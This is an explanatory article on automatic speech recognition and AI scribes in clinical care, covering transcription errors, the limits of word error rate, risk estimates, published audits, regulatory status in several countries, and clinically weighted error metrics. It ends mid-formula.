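# Speech recognition in healthcare and care-giving conversations: reliability, scarce clinical audio and the risks of transcription errors

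## How speech recognition is used in care and how its errors are counted

A speech recogniser is software that turns recorded speech into text, a task called automatic speech recognition (ASR). Doctors have dictated letters to such software for decades, but raw transcripts of conversations were rarely useful. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can now turn a rambling transcript into something that looks like a finished clinical note. A microphone records the whole consultation, and a draft note is ready soon after the patient leaves. Other people then prescribe, refer and bill from the note, and most of them did not hear the conversation, so they cannot easily tell if a word is wrong.

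### Where care services use it

Dictation is the oldest use and the easiest. One clinician speaks into a close microphone and can read the result at once. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, explain that people slow down and speak more clearly when talking to a machine, and that conversation between two humans is the hardest to recognize. Their rough error rates from 2023–4 are 1.4% of words for cleanly recorded audiobooks, 5.8% for telephone calls between strangers, 11% for calls between family members, and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. These figures are dated, but the order of difficulty probably still holds.

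An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the note. It is also called an "ambient scribe" or, by the National Health Service (NHS) in England, "ambient voice technology". In *AI Scribes in Health Care*, an editorial from August 2025, Leung, Coristine and Benis borrow a three-stage account of how clinical documentation may change. Clinicians first write their own notes with help from dictation and templates, then approve summaries that systems produce from conversations, and may eventually leave the paperwork to systems that need human help only with exceptions. The editors see health care moving firmly into the second stage.

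In automated telephone calls, patients talk to software instead of a clinician. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, studied calls from Dora, a service that uses a language model to talk to patients after cataract surgery. The software chooses its next question based on the transcript of the patient's last answer, so a wrong word can change the course of the call as well as make the record inaccurate.

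Some emergency services use speech recognition on live calls, where the caller may be shouting or crying and the call-taker has to act within seconds. Nurses and social workers have also started to record home visits, where the phone may be on a table with the television on and a relative may answer for the person being visited. These visits most resemble the dinner party among Jurafsky and Martin's examples.

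Estimates of how many clinicians use an AI scribe vary considerably by source. Canada has some of the best figures, because a public agency paid for the licences and tracked their use. Canada Health Infoway (2026) enrolled 12,019 primary care clinicians between June 2025 and February 2026. By the end of that period, more than 7,400 clinicians were using a scribe at least ten times a month, and monthly AI-assisted consultations had grown from about 244,000 to 1.22 million. *Leveraging AI Scribes to Support Family Doctors*, from the College of Family Physicians of Canada (CFPC), cites a 2026 survey in which 28% of Canadian physicians of all kinds reported using one.

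Figures from the United States and Australia need more careful reading because they measure different things. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) covers the 2,784 American hospitals that keep their records on Epic, the country's largest system. In June 2025, 62.6% of them belonged to a health group that had installed an ambient tool or was installing one, but this doesn't show how many of their doctors used it. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), only 28% of physicians reported using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes. In Australia, Wisbey (2025), in *GPs’ AI scribe use doubles in one year*, reported a poll by the general practitioners' college with 40% using scribes. The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* (2026) gives 18.7% of 1,535 GPs. The college had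 asked about use "in your general practice", which may include use by colleagues, while the later survey asked whether the doctor personally used one when consulting.

England is also expanding its use of AI notetaking. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) announced a registry of 19 self-certified suppliers. By July, NHS England planned a national rollout, starting with outpatient appointments, according to its *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*.

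### From the microphone to the record

AI scribes mostly run the same sequence of steps. Commercial products tend to hide these steps, but the builders of one scribe, Berta, published its code and an account of its use. *Berta* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alberta Health Services, the Canadian province's public health system, ran a customised version for eight months with 198 emergency physicians and 22,148 sessions. The physician starts a recording, and WhisperX, an extension of OpenAI's freely available recogniser Whisper, transcribes it. GPT-4o, a large language model, drafts a note from the transcript. The physician then edits the draft and pastes it into the patient's record.

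Transcription errors can start at the microphone. *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (Elsayed, 2026), a review of the research, lists factors that degrade recognition in clinics, including ventilation, alarms, corridor noise, echo and a microphone that is too far away or points the wrong way. If the microphone misses a word, later steps can only infer it. The recogniser then processes the audio and may write the wrong word, skip one or add one.

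The transcript also has to show who was speaking. Speaker attribution, or diarisation, assigns each stretch of speech to a person, and it easily goes wrong when people interrupt each other or answer in one syllable. If a husband says "I had a stroke in 2019" during his wife's appointment and the software attributes the line to her, her medical history will wrongly include a stroke, even though every word of the transcript is correct.

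The language model then writes the note. In a pipeline like Berta's, it works from the text alone, so it cannot check a doubtful word against the recording. It also adds errors of its own. The CFPC sorts errors in scribes' output into omissions (which it considers the most likely), factual inaccuracies, and hallucinations, such as a symptom nobody discussed.

A wrong drug in the note may therefore have come from the recogniser or the language model. The error came from the recogniser if the transcript also has the wrong drug, and from the language model if the transcript is right. Someone who compares only the finished note with the conversation cannot tell which program was at fault. The two errors need largely different remedies, since a better microphone may well fix a recognition error but will not fix one made by the language model. This is a good reason to keep the transcript, at least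 while a service is testing a product.

Clinicians are supposed to catch all these errors when they review the draft. Rob Hosking, who chairs the Australian college's technology committee, told Wisbey that "you must check every time because they do make errors", but admitted that a doctor in a hurry is tempted to import the note without checking it. Elsayed uses the term "automation complacency" for clinicians' habit of reading less closely when a note looks good enough and time is short. Clinicians also check the draft against their memory of the visit, and they may have seen several other patients since.

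An error in the record can spread when clinicians copy old notes into new ones, and other people use the notes for treatment decisions, billing and legal disputes. Berta's physicians had to paste each note in by hand, which adds a small chance of putting a correct note in the wrong patient's file.

### Why a rare drug name becomes a commoner word

Whisper and recognisers like it work in two parts. The software first cuts the recording into overlapping slices, each 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds after the last, and measures the energy of each slice in 80 or more bands of pitch. An encoder turns those measurements into a compact numerical description of the audio. A decoder then produces the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes, for every token in its vocabulary,

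P(next token | tokens written so far, audio)

which is the probability of that token given the words already on the page and the sound. Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, set out the mathematics. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, and the recogniser searches for the transcript that scores highest.

Each word a recogniser writes depends on how well it fits the sound and how well it fits the words so far, judging by the text the recogniser learned from. Checking the fit with the earlier words usually helps. It is why a recogniser writes "two tablets" and not "too tablets", which sounds identical.

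A speech recogniser's bias towards common words can do harm when the spoken word is rare. Suppose a patient says that she takes clobazam, an epilepsy drug, and the microphone picks up the word imperfectly. Clonazepam is a more familiar drug with a similar name. If the sound fits clobazam twice as well, but clonazepam was twenty times as common after "I take" in the training material, multiplying the two makes clonazepam ten times as likely. These numbers are made up, and a modern recogniser learns both influences together instead of multiplying two separate scores, but the bias works in the same direction. The error is hard to spot in the transcript because clonazepam is a real drug, correctly spelled, in a sentence that makes sense.

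Huber and Waibel measured this effect by running one version of Whisper on clearly recorded audiobooks and scoring rare words separately. The error rate was 23.3% on rare words and 2.6% on the rest, but only 3.7% overall, because about one word in twenty was rare. The speakers were not ill, interrupted or mumbling, so there is no reason to expect drug names in a consultation to be transcribed more accurately.

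Giving the recogniser a list of words to expect reduces errors. With a list of only the right rare words, the better of two add-ons to Whisper cut the 23.3% error rate to 4.6%, and adding 250 irrelevant words barely changed the result. Long lists worked less well with newer recognisers built on large language models. On YouTube recordings, one of these got 56.8% of rare words wrong with no list, 24.5% with a list of only the right words, and 48.3% when the list also included 250 irrelevant words. A hospital's drug list can contain thousands of names, far more than the lists in this test. *Contextual Biasing for ASR in Speech LLM with Common Word Cues* (2026) reports that even with such lists, errors persist on words with unusual spellings or pronunciations, and many drug names have both.

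### Counting the errors

Counting a recogniser's errors requires a reference transcript that a human has checked against the recording. A program aligns the recogniser's output with the reference in the way that needs the fewest changes, then sorts each mismatch into one of three kinds.

| Error | What the speaker said | What the recogniser wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution: one word in place of another | I take clobazam | I take clonazepam |
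| Deletion: a spoken word is missing | no chest pain | chest pain |
| Insertion: an extra word appears | he is eating | he is not eating |

Word error rate, or WER, adds them up and divides by the length of the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of words in the reference transcript. A lower score is better. Insertions add to the top of the fraction but don't change N, so a very bad transcript can score above 100%.

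The score also depends on how evaluators standardize the texts before comparing them. They normally remove capitalization and punctuation, and they have to decide whether "50 mg" matches "fifty milligrams" and whether "um" counts as a word. Two teams with different rules can get different scores from the same transcript.

Two other kinds of error, invented text and omissions, matter a great deal in care, but WER doesn't count either separately. Invented text, often called hallucination, is text that nothing in the recording supports. Recognisers sometimes produce it during pauses. WER counts it mostly as insertions, so an invented ten-word sentence about a medicine adds as much to the WER as ten stray "ums". An omission is something said in the conversation that is missing from the transcript or the note. WER counts omissions from a transcript as deletions. It can't measure omissions from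 a note, because a note is supposed to be shorter than the conversation, so a person has to judge whether the missing detail belonged there. The ordinary WER formula also ignores who was speaking, so an otherwise perfect transcript that attributes all of a wife's lines to her husband has a WER of zero.

Ellis and colleagues have an example that shows how little one error can weigh. The true sentence is "there is some extra bleeding", and the recogniser writes "there isn't some extra bleeding". One word out of five is a substitution, with no deletions or insertions, so the WER for the sentence is 1/5, or 20%. (If the tidying rules split "isn't" into "is not", the error becomes an insertion and the score stays the same.)

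If the sentence came from a consultation of 1,500 words and the recogniser got everything else right, the WER would be 1/1,500, or about 0.07%. That length is realistic. The Alberta sessions averaged 7.6 minutes, and people in one large collection of telephone conversations that Jurafsky and Martin describe spoke about 208 words a minute, which gives just under 1,600 words. The transcript would be more than 99.9% accurate, but it would no longer report the patient's bleeding. A careful reader might notice the odd grammar of "isn't some extra bleeding", but a language model writing the note could easily change it to "no extra bleeding", leaving the reader no sign of the error.

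A second transcript of the same consultation might keep the mention of bleeding but drop thirty "ums" that the reference includes. Its WER would be 2%, thirty times that of the first transcript, but no clinician would care about the missing words. Behling (2026) likewise criticises WER in *MedWER*, because a transcript can swap drug names while 95% of its words are correct. When Ellis and colleagues asked clinicians to rate the clinical impact of real transcription errors, WER corresponded poorly to their ratings.

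## Deciding how reliable a transcript must be

A care service buying a speech recogniser has to specify how reliable its transcripts must be. The harm from a wrong word depends on what people or software do with the transcript next, so no single word error rate is the right requirement for every use.

### The same error in four uses

Take the patient who says she takes clobazam, and the recogniser that writes clonazepam.

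When a doctor dictates a letter and the software gets a drug name wrong, the error appears on the screen within seconds. The doctor is best placed to notice it because she knows which drug she named, though she may still miss it. Errors in dictation mostly waste time, so a sensible requirement is that dictating and correcting a letter should take less time than typing it.

An AI scribe's draft usually waits longer to be checked. NHS England's *AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, an overview for hospital boards, describes a summary that the clinician validates after the visit, which in a busy clinic can mean hours later. By then the doctor may remember only that an epilepsy drug began with "clo", and sign a draft that names the wrong one. Omissions are even easier to miss because there is no wrong word to notice. The requirement should be strict for drugs, doses,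 allergies and words like "no" and "not", but it can be fairly relaxed for the rest. The doctor should also be able to check doubtful words against the transcript or the recording.

Sometimes software processes a transcript before anyone reads it. A coding system may copy a drug name such as clonazepam into the patient's coded medication list, where other programs can use it for years without anyone rereading the original sentence. In a triage system, which sorts patients by urgency, missing "I can't breathe" can be fatal, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary call-back. A triage service therefore needs separate limits for missed danger phrases and false alarms, rather than a single error rate averaged over all words, which would hide both.

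A telephone agent acts before any clinician sees the transcript. If Dora, the service that calls patients after cataract surgery, transcribes "there is some extra bleeding" as "there isn't some extra bleeding", it will probably not ask how much bleeding there is or when it started. The transcript then lacks the answers that might have shown a reviewer that something was wrong. Unlike a scribe, though, an agent can read an answer back and ask the patient to confirm it. A service can require this for every answer that would change the outcome of the call, and require a transfer to a person when the patient disagrees.

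### Weighing severity against probability

Makers of medical devices already have a method for setting requirements like these. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing their risks, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The manufacturer lists the ways its product could hurt someone, estimates both quantities for each, and compares the results with limits set in advance. It reduces the risks that exceed the limits, decides whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, and keeps checking its estimates after release. The standard does not set a limit on acceptable risk, so two manufacturers can both follow it and accept different levels of risk.

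The probability is easier to estimate in two parts:

P(harm) = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that an error puts a patient in a hazardous situation, such as a prescriber reading the wrong drug name in a signed note. P2 is the probability that this situation leads to harm. For a scribe, P1 depends on the recogniser, the language model and the person reviewing the draft. P2 depends on the rest of the service, including any pharmacist who knows the patient and questions the changed prescription. A hospital can lower the risk by reducing either probability, sometimes without changing the recogniser.

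Different transcription errors warrant different limits because some are more harmful than others. A scribe could leave out every "um" without hurting anybody, but one wrong allergy in ten thousand notes may be too many.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, tells manufacturers in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) to reduce risk through design first, then through other protective measures, and to treat warnings as the weakest option. For a scribe, design could mean a better microphone, or a check of each drug name against the patient's existing prescriptions. A protective measure could be a screen that highlights doubtful drug names and blocks signing until the clinician has confirmed them. A notice that AI can make mistakes is a warning, as is an instruction to read the draft carefully if the software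 does nothing to enforce it.

Health services in England have to go through a similar exercise for all digital products, including those that are not medical devices. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* refers to two safety standards. Under DCB0129, the supplier writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the product is safe enough. Under DCB0160, the hospital or practice writes its own safety case for its planned use of the product, and keeps a hazard log of what could go wrong and what it has done about it. One hazard in the guidance, which even perfect speech recognition would not prevent, is that a scribe records a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis.

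### From an error rate to a number of patients

One serious error in a thousand notes sounds excellent. Suppose, though, that a health system gives a scribe to 5,000 clinicians, who each hold 20 consultations a day on 220 days a year:

5,000 × 20 × 220 = 22,000,000 consultations a year

These inputs are assumptions, but the total is plausible. Canada's publicly funded programme had reached 1.22 million AI-assisted consultations a month by February 2026, or about 14.6 million a year.

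At one serious error per 1,000 drafts, the system produces 22,000 faulty notes a year. If clinicians catch 90% of them on review, 2,200 remain, or ten every working day. If someone then acts on one in twenty of those before anybody corrects it, 110 patients a year get care based on a serious error. The result is very sensitive to the first two assumptions:

| Serious errors in drafts | Faulty notes left if review catches 50% | If it catches 90% | If it catches 99% |
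|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 110,000 | 22,000 | 2,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11,000 | 2,200 | 220 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,100 | 220 | 22 |

A service can also work backwards from the harm it will tolerate. If it will accept 220 faulty notes a year and expects review to catch 90%, the drafts may contain one serious error in 10,000. If review catches only half, the limit tightens to one in 50,000. Even this limit is probably too lenient, because the calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to catch. Recognisers tend to replace rare words with plausible common ones, and readers are most likely to miss those errors.

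An individual clinician would hardly notice the problem. A clinician in the first example, with 4,400 consultations a year, would see four or five serious errors in drafts each year and sign a faulty note less than once every two years. Thousands of clinicians could honestly report that the scribe works well while the system as a whole files ten faulty notes a day. Clinicians' impressions are worth collecting, but they can't show whether a product meets a requirement of this kind.

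The audits published so far find error rates far above one in a thousand, though they count different things. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. After two AI models had tried to refute each suspected error, 31.3% of notes still contained at least one. Many errors were invented patient identities or dates, which a link to the patient's record would have prevented. Excluding those, 24.8% of notes contained an error. Not all the remaining errors were serious, and speech recognition can't have caused them all, because one of the three products received written transcripts instead of audio.

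In the same audit, between 28% and 97% of a sample of the notes contained an error, depending on how strict a standard the reviewers applied. A contract that allows "one serious error per 1,000 notes" therefore means very little unless it also defines which errors are serious and specifies the person or program that will judge them.

CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, voluntary guidance from the Coalition for Health AI in the United States, says that no validated universal threshold exists for transcript reliability. It suggests that hospitals aim for zero known clinically significant errors when a clinician signs the note. That aim is sound, but a hospital that never audits its notes would meet it because it would not know of any errors. As a local target before deployment, CHAI suggests that a product capture at least 90% of the medical terms in a human-checked transcript,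 and that the hospital escalate any missed high-risk drug, allergy or diagnosis. The second condition matters more, since a product could capture 90% of medical terms and still miss a penicillin allergy.

### As good as what?

Doctors also make mistakes in their notes, so they would not meet a standard of perfection either. A fairer requirement might be that an automated scribe does no worse than whatever it replaces.

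In the best direct comparison so far, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave the same five standardised primary-care cases to eleven AI scribes and eighteen human note-takers. Thirty raters scored the notes on a modified version of the PDQI-9, a note-quality scale, without knowing which notes were AI-written. Fox and colleagues report that the AI notes scored lower on every part of the scale. TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* adds that some recordings included background noise, speakers in face masks or non-native English speakers, and that the scribes were less consistent than the humans in those cases.

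Five cases are too few to represent primary care. The humans also worked from recordings, which probably spared them the interruptions and fatigue of a real clinic. The scale is unreliable too. When two people rated the same 220 emergency department notes in an earlier study, their scores had a correlation of only 0.07, which is close to zero. But random disagreement between raters usually hides a difference between two groups, so it is unlikely to explain one that appears on every part of the scale. The scribes probably wrote worse notes on these cases, but we still don't know how much worse their notes would be than those of a tired doctor at the end of the day.

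An AI scribe's error rate is easier to judge alongside the rate for human notes. Palm and colleagues (2025) looked for unsupported statements in AI notes and physicians' notes of the same consultations. Fox and colleagues report that 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes had one. The comparison makes the AI's problem look smaller than the 31% alone would suggest, but still real. Some of the physicians' "unsupported" statements may also have been true, since a doctor can write down a rash that she saw but never mentioned aloud. Fox and colleagues argue that when a test flags a fifth of doctors' notes, the results reflect the test as much as the product. Even so, the physicians did better than the scribe in an evaluation by the scribe's own vendor.

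A service might reasonably accept somewhat worse notes if the benefits are large enough. Some of the evidence on those benefits comes from randomised trials. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of working for two months. Time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% more with Nabla than in the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). With DAX it fell by 1.7% more, but the interval ran from a 9.4% fall to a 5.9% rise, so DAX may have saved no time. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the saving in those visits may have been larger.

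Scores for burnout and workload improved somewhat with both products, although the researchers want larger trials to confirm this. CHAI also cites a second randomised trial, by Afshar and colleagues, as a benchmark for burnout. In that trial, work exhaustion fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and the drop was sustained over 24 weeks.

The trial by Lukac and colleagues is decent evidence that some scribes save time, which it measured from computer logs, but weak evidence about whether they are safe, because it measured accuracy by asking the physicians. The physicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", with average answers of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale, and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. A survey like this cannot detect an error that each doctor signs off on once every two years.

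Services may also use the saved time for more appointments, which would make review worse by giving clinicians more drafts to check. CHAI's benchmark for productivity, taken from a study by Holmgren and colleagues, is a 2.8% increase in weekly appointments after clinicians adopt a scribe. Rebecca Andrews, a physician who commented on the eleven-scribe study for TechTarget, said that the time saved on writing notes had gone into reviewing them.

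### Is a British scribe a medical device?

Published accounts disagree about whether AI scribes need medical device status. Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (January 2026), advice from a committee that represents local GPs, says that scribes need "MHRA Class 1 medical device status". The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* says that the MHRA has not classified scribes as medical devices. They differ mainly because the official position changed on 29 July 2026, between the two publications.

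NHS England took the stricter view first. It published its first guidance on scribes on 27 April 2025. Burges Salmon's *AI enabled ambient scribing in healthcare new guidance*, a law firm's summary, says that a tool could need MHRA registration because it used generative AI for further processing such as summarisation. A priority notification followed on 9 June 2025. According to Essex LMC, products that summarised medical information needed Class I status, and those that offered diagnoses, management plans, referrals or calculations needed at least Class IIa. NHS England opened its supplier registry on 16 January 2026, and suppliers needed Class I registration to join.

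*Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a review carried out in November 2025, found 118 products marketed as AI scribes, 15 of which UK users could not access. Only nine of the 118 claimed to be Class I medical devices, and the reviewers found only six of those nine on the MHRA's register.

The MHRA's guidance of 29 July 2026 then set out how it reads the existing law in Great Britain. Software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The MHRA gives these examples of products that are not devices, provided that they add no clinical recommendations and a clinician reviews the output:

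- a transcript or summary of a consultation
- structured data for a problem list or medication list
- suggested clinical codes that match terms somebody actually said
- a draft letter or discharge summary

A scribe becomes a medical device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or if it files notes and orders tests without a clinician's review. Its advertising can also make it one. The MHRA describes two scribes with identical functions, one of which is a device only because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer in the small print does not cancel such a claim.

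*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA to hospital leaders, confirmed this position on the same day, and NHS England revised its guidance to match. The MHRA's page is dated 29 July and excludes summaries as well as transcription, although The Next Web dates it to August and mentions only transcription. An ordinary scribe, which drafts a note for a clinician to check, is therefore not currently a medical device in Great Britain, but a telephone agent that monitors patients after surgery and acts on their answers probably is.

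Hospitals still have duties when they use a scribe that isn't a medical device. The safety standards still apply, users must approve the output before anyone relies on it, and NHS England wants hospitals to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. The joint letter says contracts should let a hospital check performance and manage changes, including updates to the supplier's AI model. None of these duties includes a required level of accuracy. NHS England's guidance gives 99.9% as an example target for system availability, but leaves each organisation to define its own accuracy measures.

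The rules may change again. In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent National Commission on AI in healthcare. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) lists the commission's main recommendations from 10 September 2026. New AI models would start under close supervision and be authorised more fully as evidence accumulates. AI devices would be monitored continuously in real use, the public could look up their safety records, and the MHRA would get stronger enforcement powers.

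These proposals mostly concern products already classed as medical devices. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports two that matter more for ordinary scribes. The Commission wants a clearer definition of a medical device, and contracts that divide responsibility between supplier and hospital so that frontline staff do not carry all of it. The government has promised a formal response.

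### Rules in the United States, the European Union and Australia

The American position resembles the British one. HIT Consultant (2025) explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI tools intended to diagnose, prevent or treat disease, while other health tools fall under a patchwork of policies from the Department of Health and Human Services, the Federal Trade Commission and the states. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 also excludes software for administrative support from the definition of a device. The maker of a scribe that only drafts notes therefore has a good case that the product falls outside the FDA's remit.

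The European Union's Regulation 2017/745 also starts from the manufacturer's intended purpose, but it classifies software devices more strictly. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into Class IIa or higher, so an outside body has to certify it. These rules also apply in Northern Ireland, so a supplier that has settled its software's status in Great Britain has to assess it again for Northern Ireland. Separately, the EU's AI Act treats software that triages emergency patients or sorts emergency calls as high-risk.

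A supplier's own description of its product may be unreliable. Yesil (2026), in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules*, reports that Australia's regulator examined twelve scribes and found that eight had functions that made them medical devices. None of the suppliers had registered its product as one, and they relied on standard disclaimers instead.

### The argument over stricter rules

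The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues for treating all scribes as devices. The college says a summary is never just a record, because the software selects what is important enough to include and doctors then make decisions based on that selection. In an example Andrews gave TechTarget, one of her patients said that she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe recorded her as a vegetarian. The college also objects that two similar products can face different rules because of how their makers market them, as the MHRA's own pair of identical scribes shows. It expects more of the responsibility to fall on individual clinicians and hospitals when something goes wrong.

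Patients have started to report such errors. The Next Web reports that Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, has collected cases that include a prescribed drug replaced by another with a similar name, and that patients were often the ones who noticed the errors.

There are reasonable arguments against stricter rules. techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), a statement from the technology industry's trade body, welcomes the clarity of the new guidance. Tim Cooper, a GP who is also a clinical director at the scribe company Heidi, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read drafts critically. Both have an obvious commercial interest. The Commission, which has no such interest, makes a point that is more awkward for supporters of stricter rules. It says the present framework makes it hard to update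 AI models promptly, even when an update would make them safer. Full device regulation could leave hospitals using an older and worse recogniser while a better one waits for approval.

The rule that the MHRA's guidance displaced was also weaker than it sounds. Manufacturers declare Class I status themselves, and only Class IIa and above require a certificate from an outside body, so Class I registration never showed that anyone independent had counted a scribe's errors. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* lists TORTUS, a British scribe that took part in an MHRA testing programme, as "self-declared" Class I. The Commission found that self-declaration leaves regulators with a limited understanding of a product's risks and benefits.

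Class I status did bring duties after the sale, and these are the strongest argument for stricter rules. A device manufacturer must monitor its product's performance and report serious incidents to the MHRA. The maker of an ordinary scribe has no such duty under device law, so reporting now depends on hospitals noticing errors and passing them on. With ten faulty notes a day spread across 5,000 clinicians, each hospital would see only a few, and might never recognise a pattern that the supplier could see at once. A regulator could require suppliers to report incidents without putting every scribe through full device approval, which seems a better first step than what either side prefers. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, the national safety investigator, says in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) that it has opened an investigation into ambient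 voice technology in hospitals, where it considers the implications for patient safety "not fully understood".

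## Scoring errors by their clinical consequence

A hospital that allows one serious error per 1,000 notes needs a way to tell serious errors from trivial ones. Word error rate can't do this because it gives every word the same weight. Alternatives range from counting errors only in important words to having a clinician, or a language model in place of one, rate how much each error matters.

### Counting only the words that matter

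The simplest change is to ignore most of the transcript. Adedeji, Joshi and Doohan (2024), in *The Sound of Healthcare*, used a Google service to pick out the medical terms in 57 mock consultations and calculated an error rate on those terms alone. Other researchers check only negations, or only numbers and units. Each check misses errors that another would catch:

| What the speaker said | What the recogniser wrote | WER | Medical terms only | Negations only | Numbers and units only |
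|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I take clobazam | I take clonazepam | 1 error | 1 error | none | none |
| no chest pain | chest pain | 1 error | none | 1 error | none |
| take 500 mg | take 50 mg | 1 error | none | none | 1 error |
| um, yes | yes | 1 error | none | none | none |
| (silence) | take aspirin | 2 errors | 1 error or none, depending on the formula | none | none |

Behling's tool, MedWER, uses a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. It deletes everything not on the list from both the reference and the recogniser's output, then calculates WER on what remains. A phrase such as "insulin glargine" counts as one unit, so a recogniser that writes "insulin lispro", a different insulin, gets no credit for the word "insulin".

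Only 2.7% of the words in Behling's test on the same mock consultations were medical terms, so errors in them barely affect WER. MedASR, a recogniser trained on doctors' dictation, had a WER of 42.8% on these conversations, against 19.1% for a small version of Whisper. Their error rates on medical terms were almost the same, at 24.5% and 23.4%. A buyer who compared only the medical-term rates would miss MedASR's much higher error rate on the other words, which include "no" and "not".

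The medical-term error rate also depends on how the terms are chosen. Behling rescored the same transcripts using terms picked by a language-processing program, and Whisper's rate on a set of accented English recordings rose from 30.8% to 39.2%. The new terms didn't reverse any statistically clear ranking of two recognisers. The rate is therefore more useful for comparing products on the same list of terms than as a figure on its own.

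Any term missing from the list is not counted. Behling's list has no separate vocabulary for laboratory tests or bacteria. It included 79% of the words in the generic names of drugs covered by British Columbia's public plan, after Behling had discarded truncated and abbreviated entries. Behling's company sells a dictation product and evaluates it with this tool.

Some formulas also ignore invented terms. *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR* (2026), a study of speech recognition in Hausa, a West African language, measures the proportion of medical terms in the reference transcript that are missing from the output. This score doesn't worsen if the recogniser adds a drug that nobody mentioned. MedWER counts such additions, so a buyer should ask which kind of formula a supplier used.

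*Beyond WER* (2026), a test of AI scribes in noise, measures negation errors as the percentage of conversations in which at least one clinical finding flips between present and absent, as when "no fever" becomes "fever". A conversation with ten reversals counts the same as one with a single reversal. Longer conversations also give more chances for a reversal, so the rate is hard to compare between services whose consultations differ in length.

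Checks on numbers and units usually require an exact match. *VoiceCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for speech that software will act on, scores each value separately and also scores whole segments, which pass only if every value is right. Across 19 recognisers, accuracy on single values was about the same in segments with few values (83.6%) and segments with many (84.8%), but the share of segments that passed fell from 63.5% to 41.4%.

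A prescription is transcribed correctly only if the drug, dose, unit, frequency and duration are all right. If a recogniser gets each one right 84% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right only 42% of the time (0.84 to the fifth power). *VoiceCodeBench* gives a wrong dosage the same weight as a mistyped name, so even an exact check doesn't measure the clinical consequences of an error.

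### Comparing meanings instead of words

Semantic similarity scores don't need word lists. Typically, a language model turns each text into long lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and the score measures how close the numbers are. Harmless rewording therefore has little effect on the score. But a sentence and its negation can also get a high score, because they are about the same subject and share most of their words.

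Ellis and colleagues give an example from a mock consultation. A doctor asks a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat, which can be signs of a life-threatening allergic reaction. The patient answers "Not throat" but can feel something in the lips. The recogniser transcribes this answer as "not so", which leaves it unclear what the patient denied. The WER is only 12%, and BERTScore, a common similarity measure, is 0.97 out of 1.

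Another patient, asked about nausea and vomiting, says "been feeling fine actually", and the recogniser writes "it's sitting fine actually". The meaning is preserved, but the WER is 33% and BERTScore falls to 0.89. Clinicians rated the throat error as significant and this one as harmless, but all 28 automatic metrics that the researchers tried scored the harmless error as worse. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so the rest of the study gives a better idea of how often it happens.

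### Asking clinicians to grade the errors

Ellis and colleagues used the patients' side of 21 mock GP consultations and 21 real calls from Dora, the telephone service for cataract patients. Deepgram's Nova-3 transcribed the consultations and Google's Chirp transcribed the calls. They selected 298 pairs of what a patient said and what the recogniser wrote, and supplied the few turns before each pair as context.

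Two ophthalmologists, with seven and eight years of postgraduate experience, graded every pair independently. They had to decide whether the error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition if they had only the transcript to read. Their instructions defined three grades:

| Grade | Effect on the clinician's understanding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | "not painful, just a bit gritty" becomes "not painful, just bit gritty" |
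| 1 | A change with minimal clinical impact | An occasional smoker who doesn't vape seems to vape as well |
| 2 | A change with significant clinical impact | "it's not painful, just a bit gritty" becomes "it's painful" |

The ophthalmologists gave the same grade to 79% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.54. They mostly disagreed over whether an error had no impact or minimal impact. They then met to settle their differences, and the agreed grades became the reference labels for the rest of the study.

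Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

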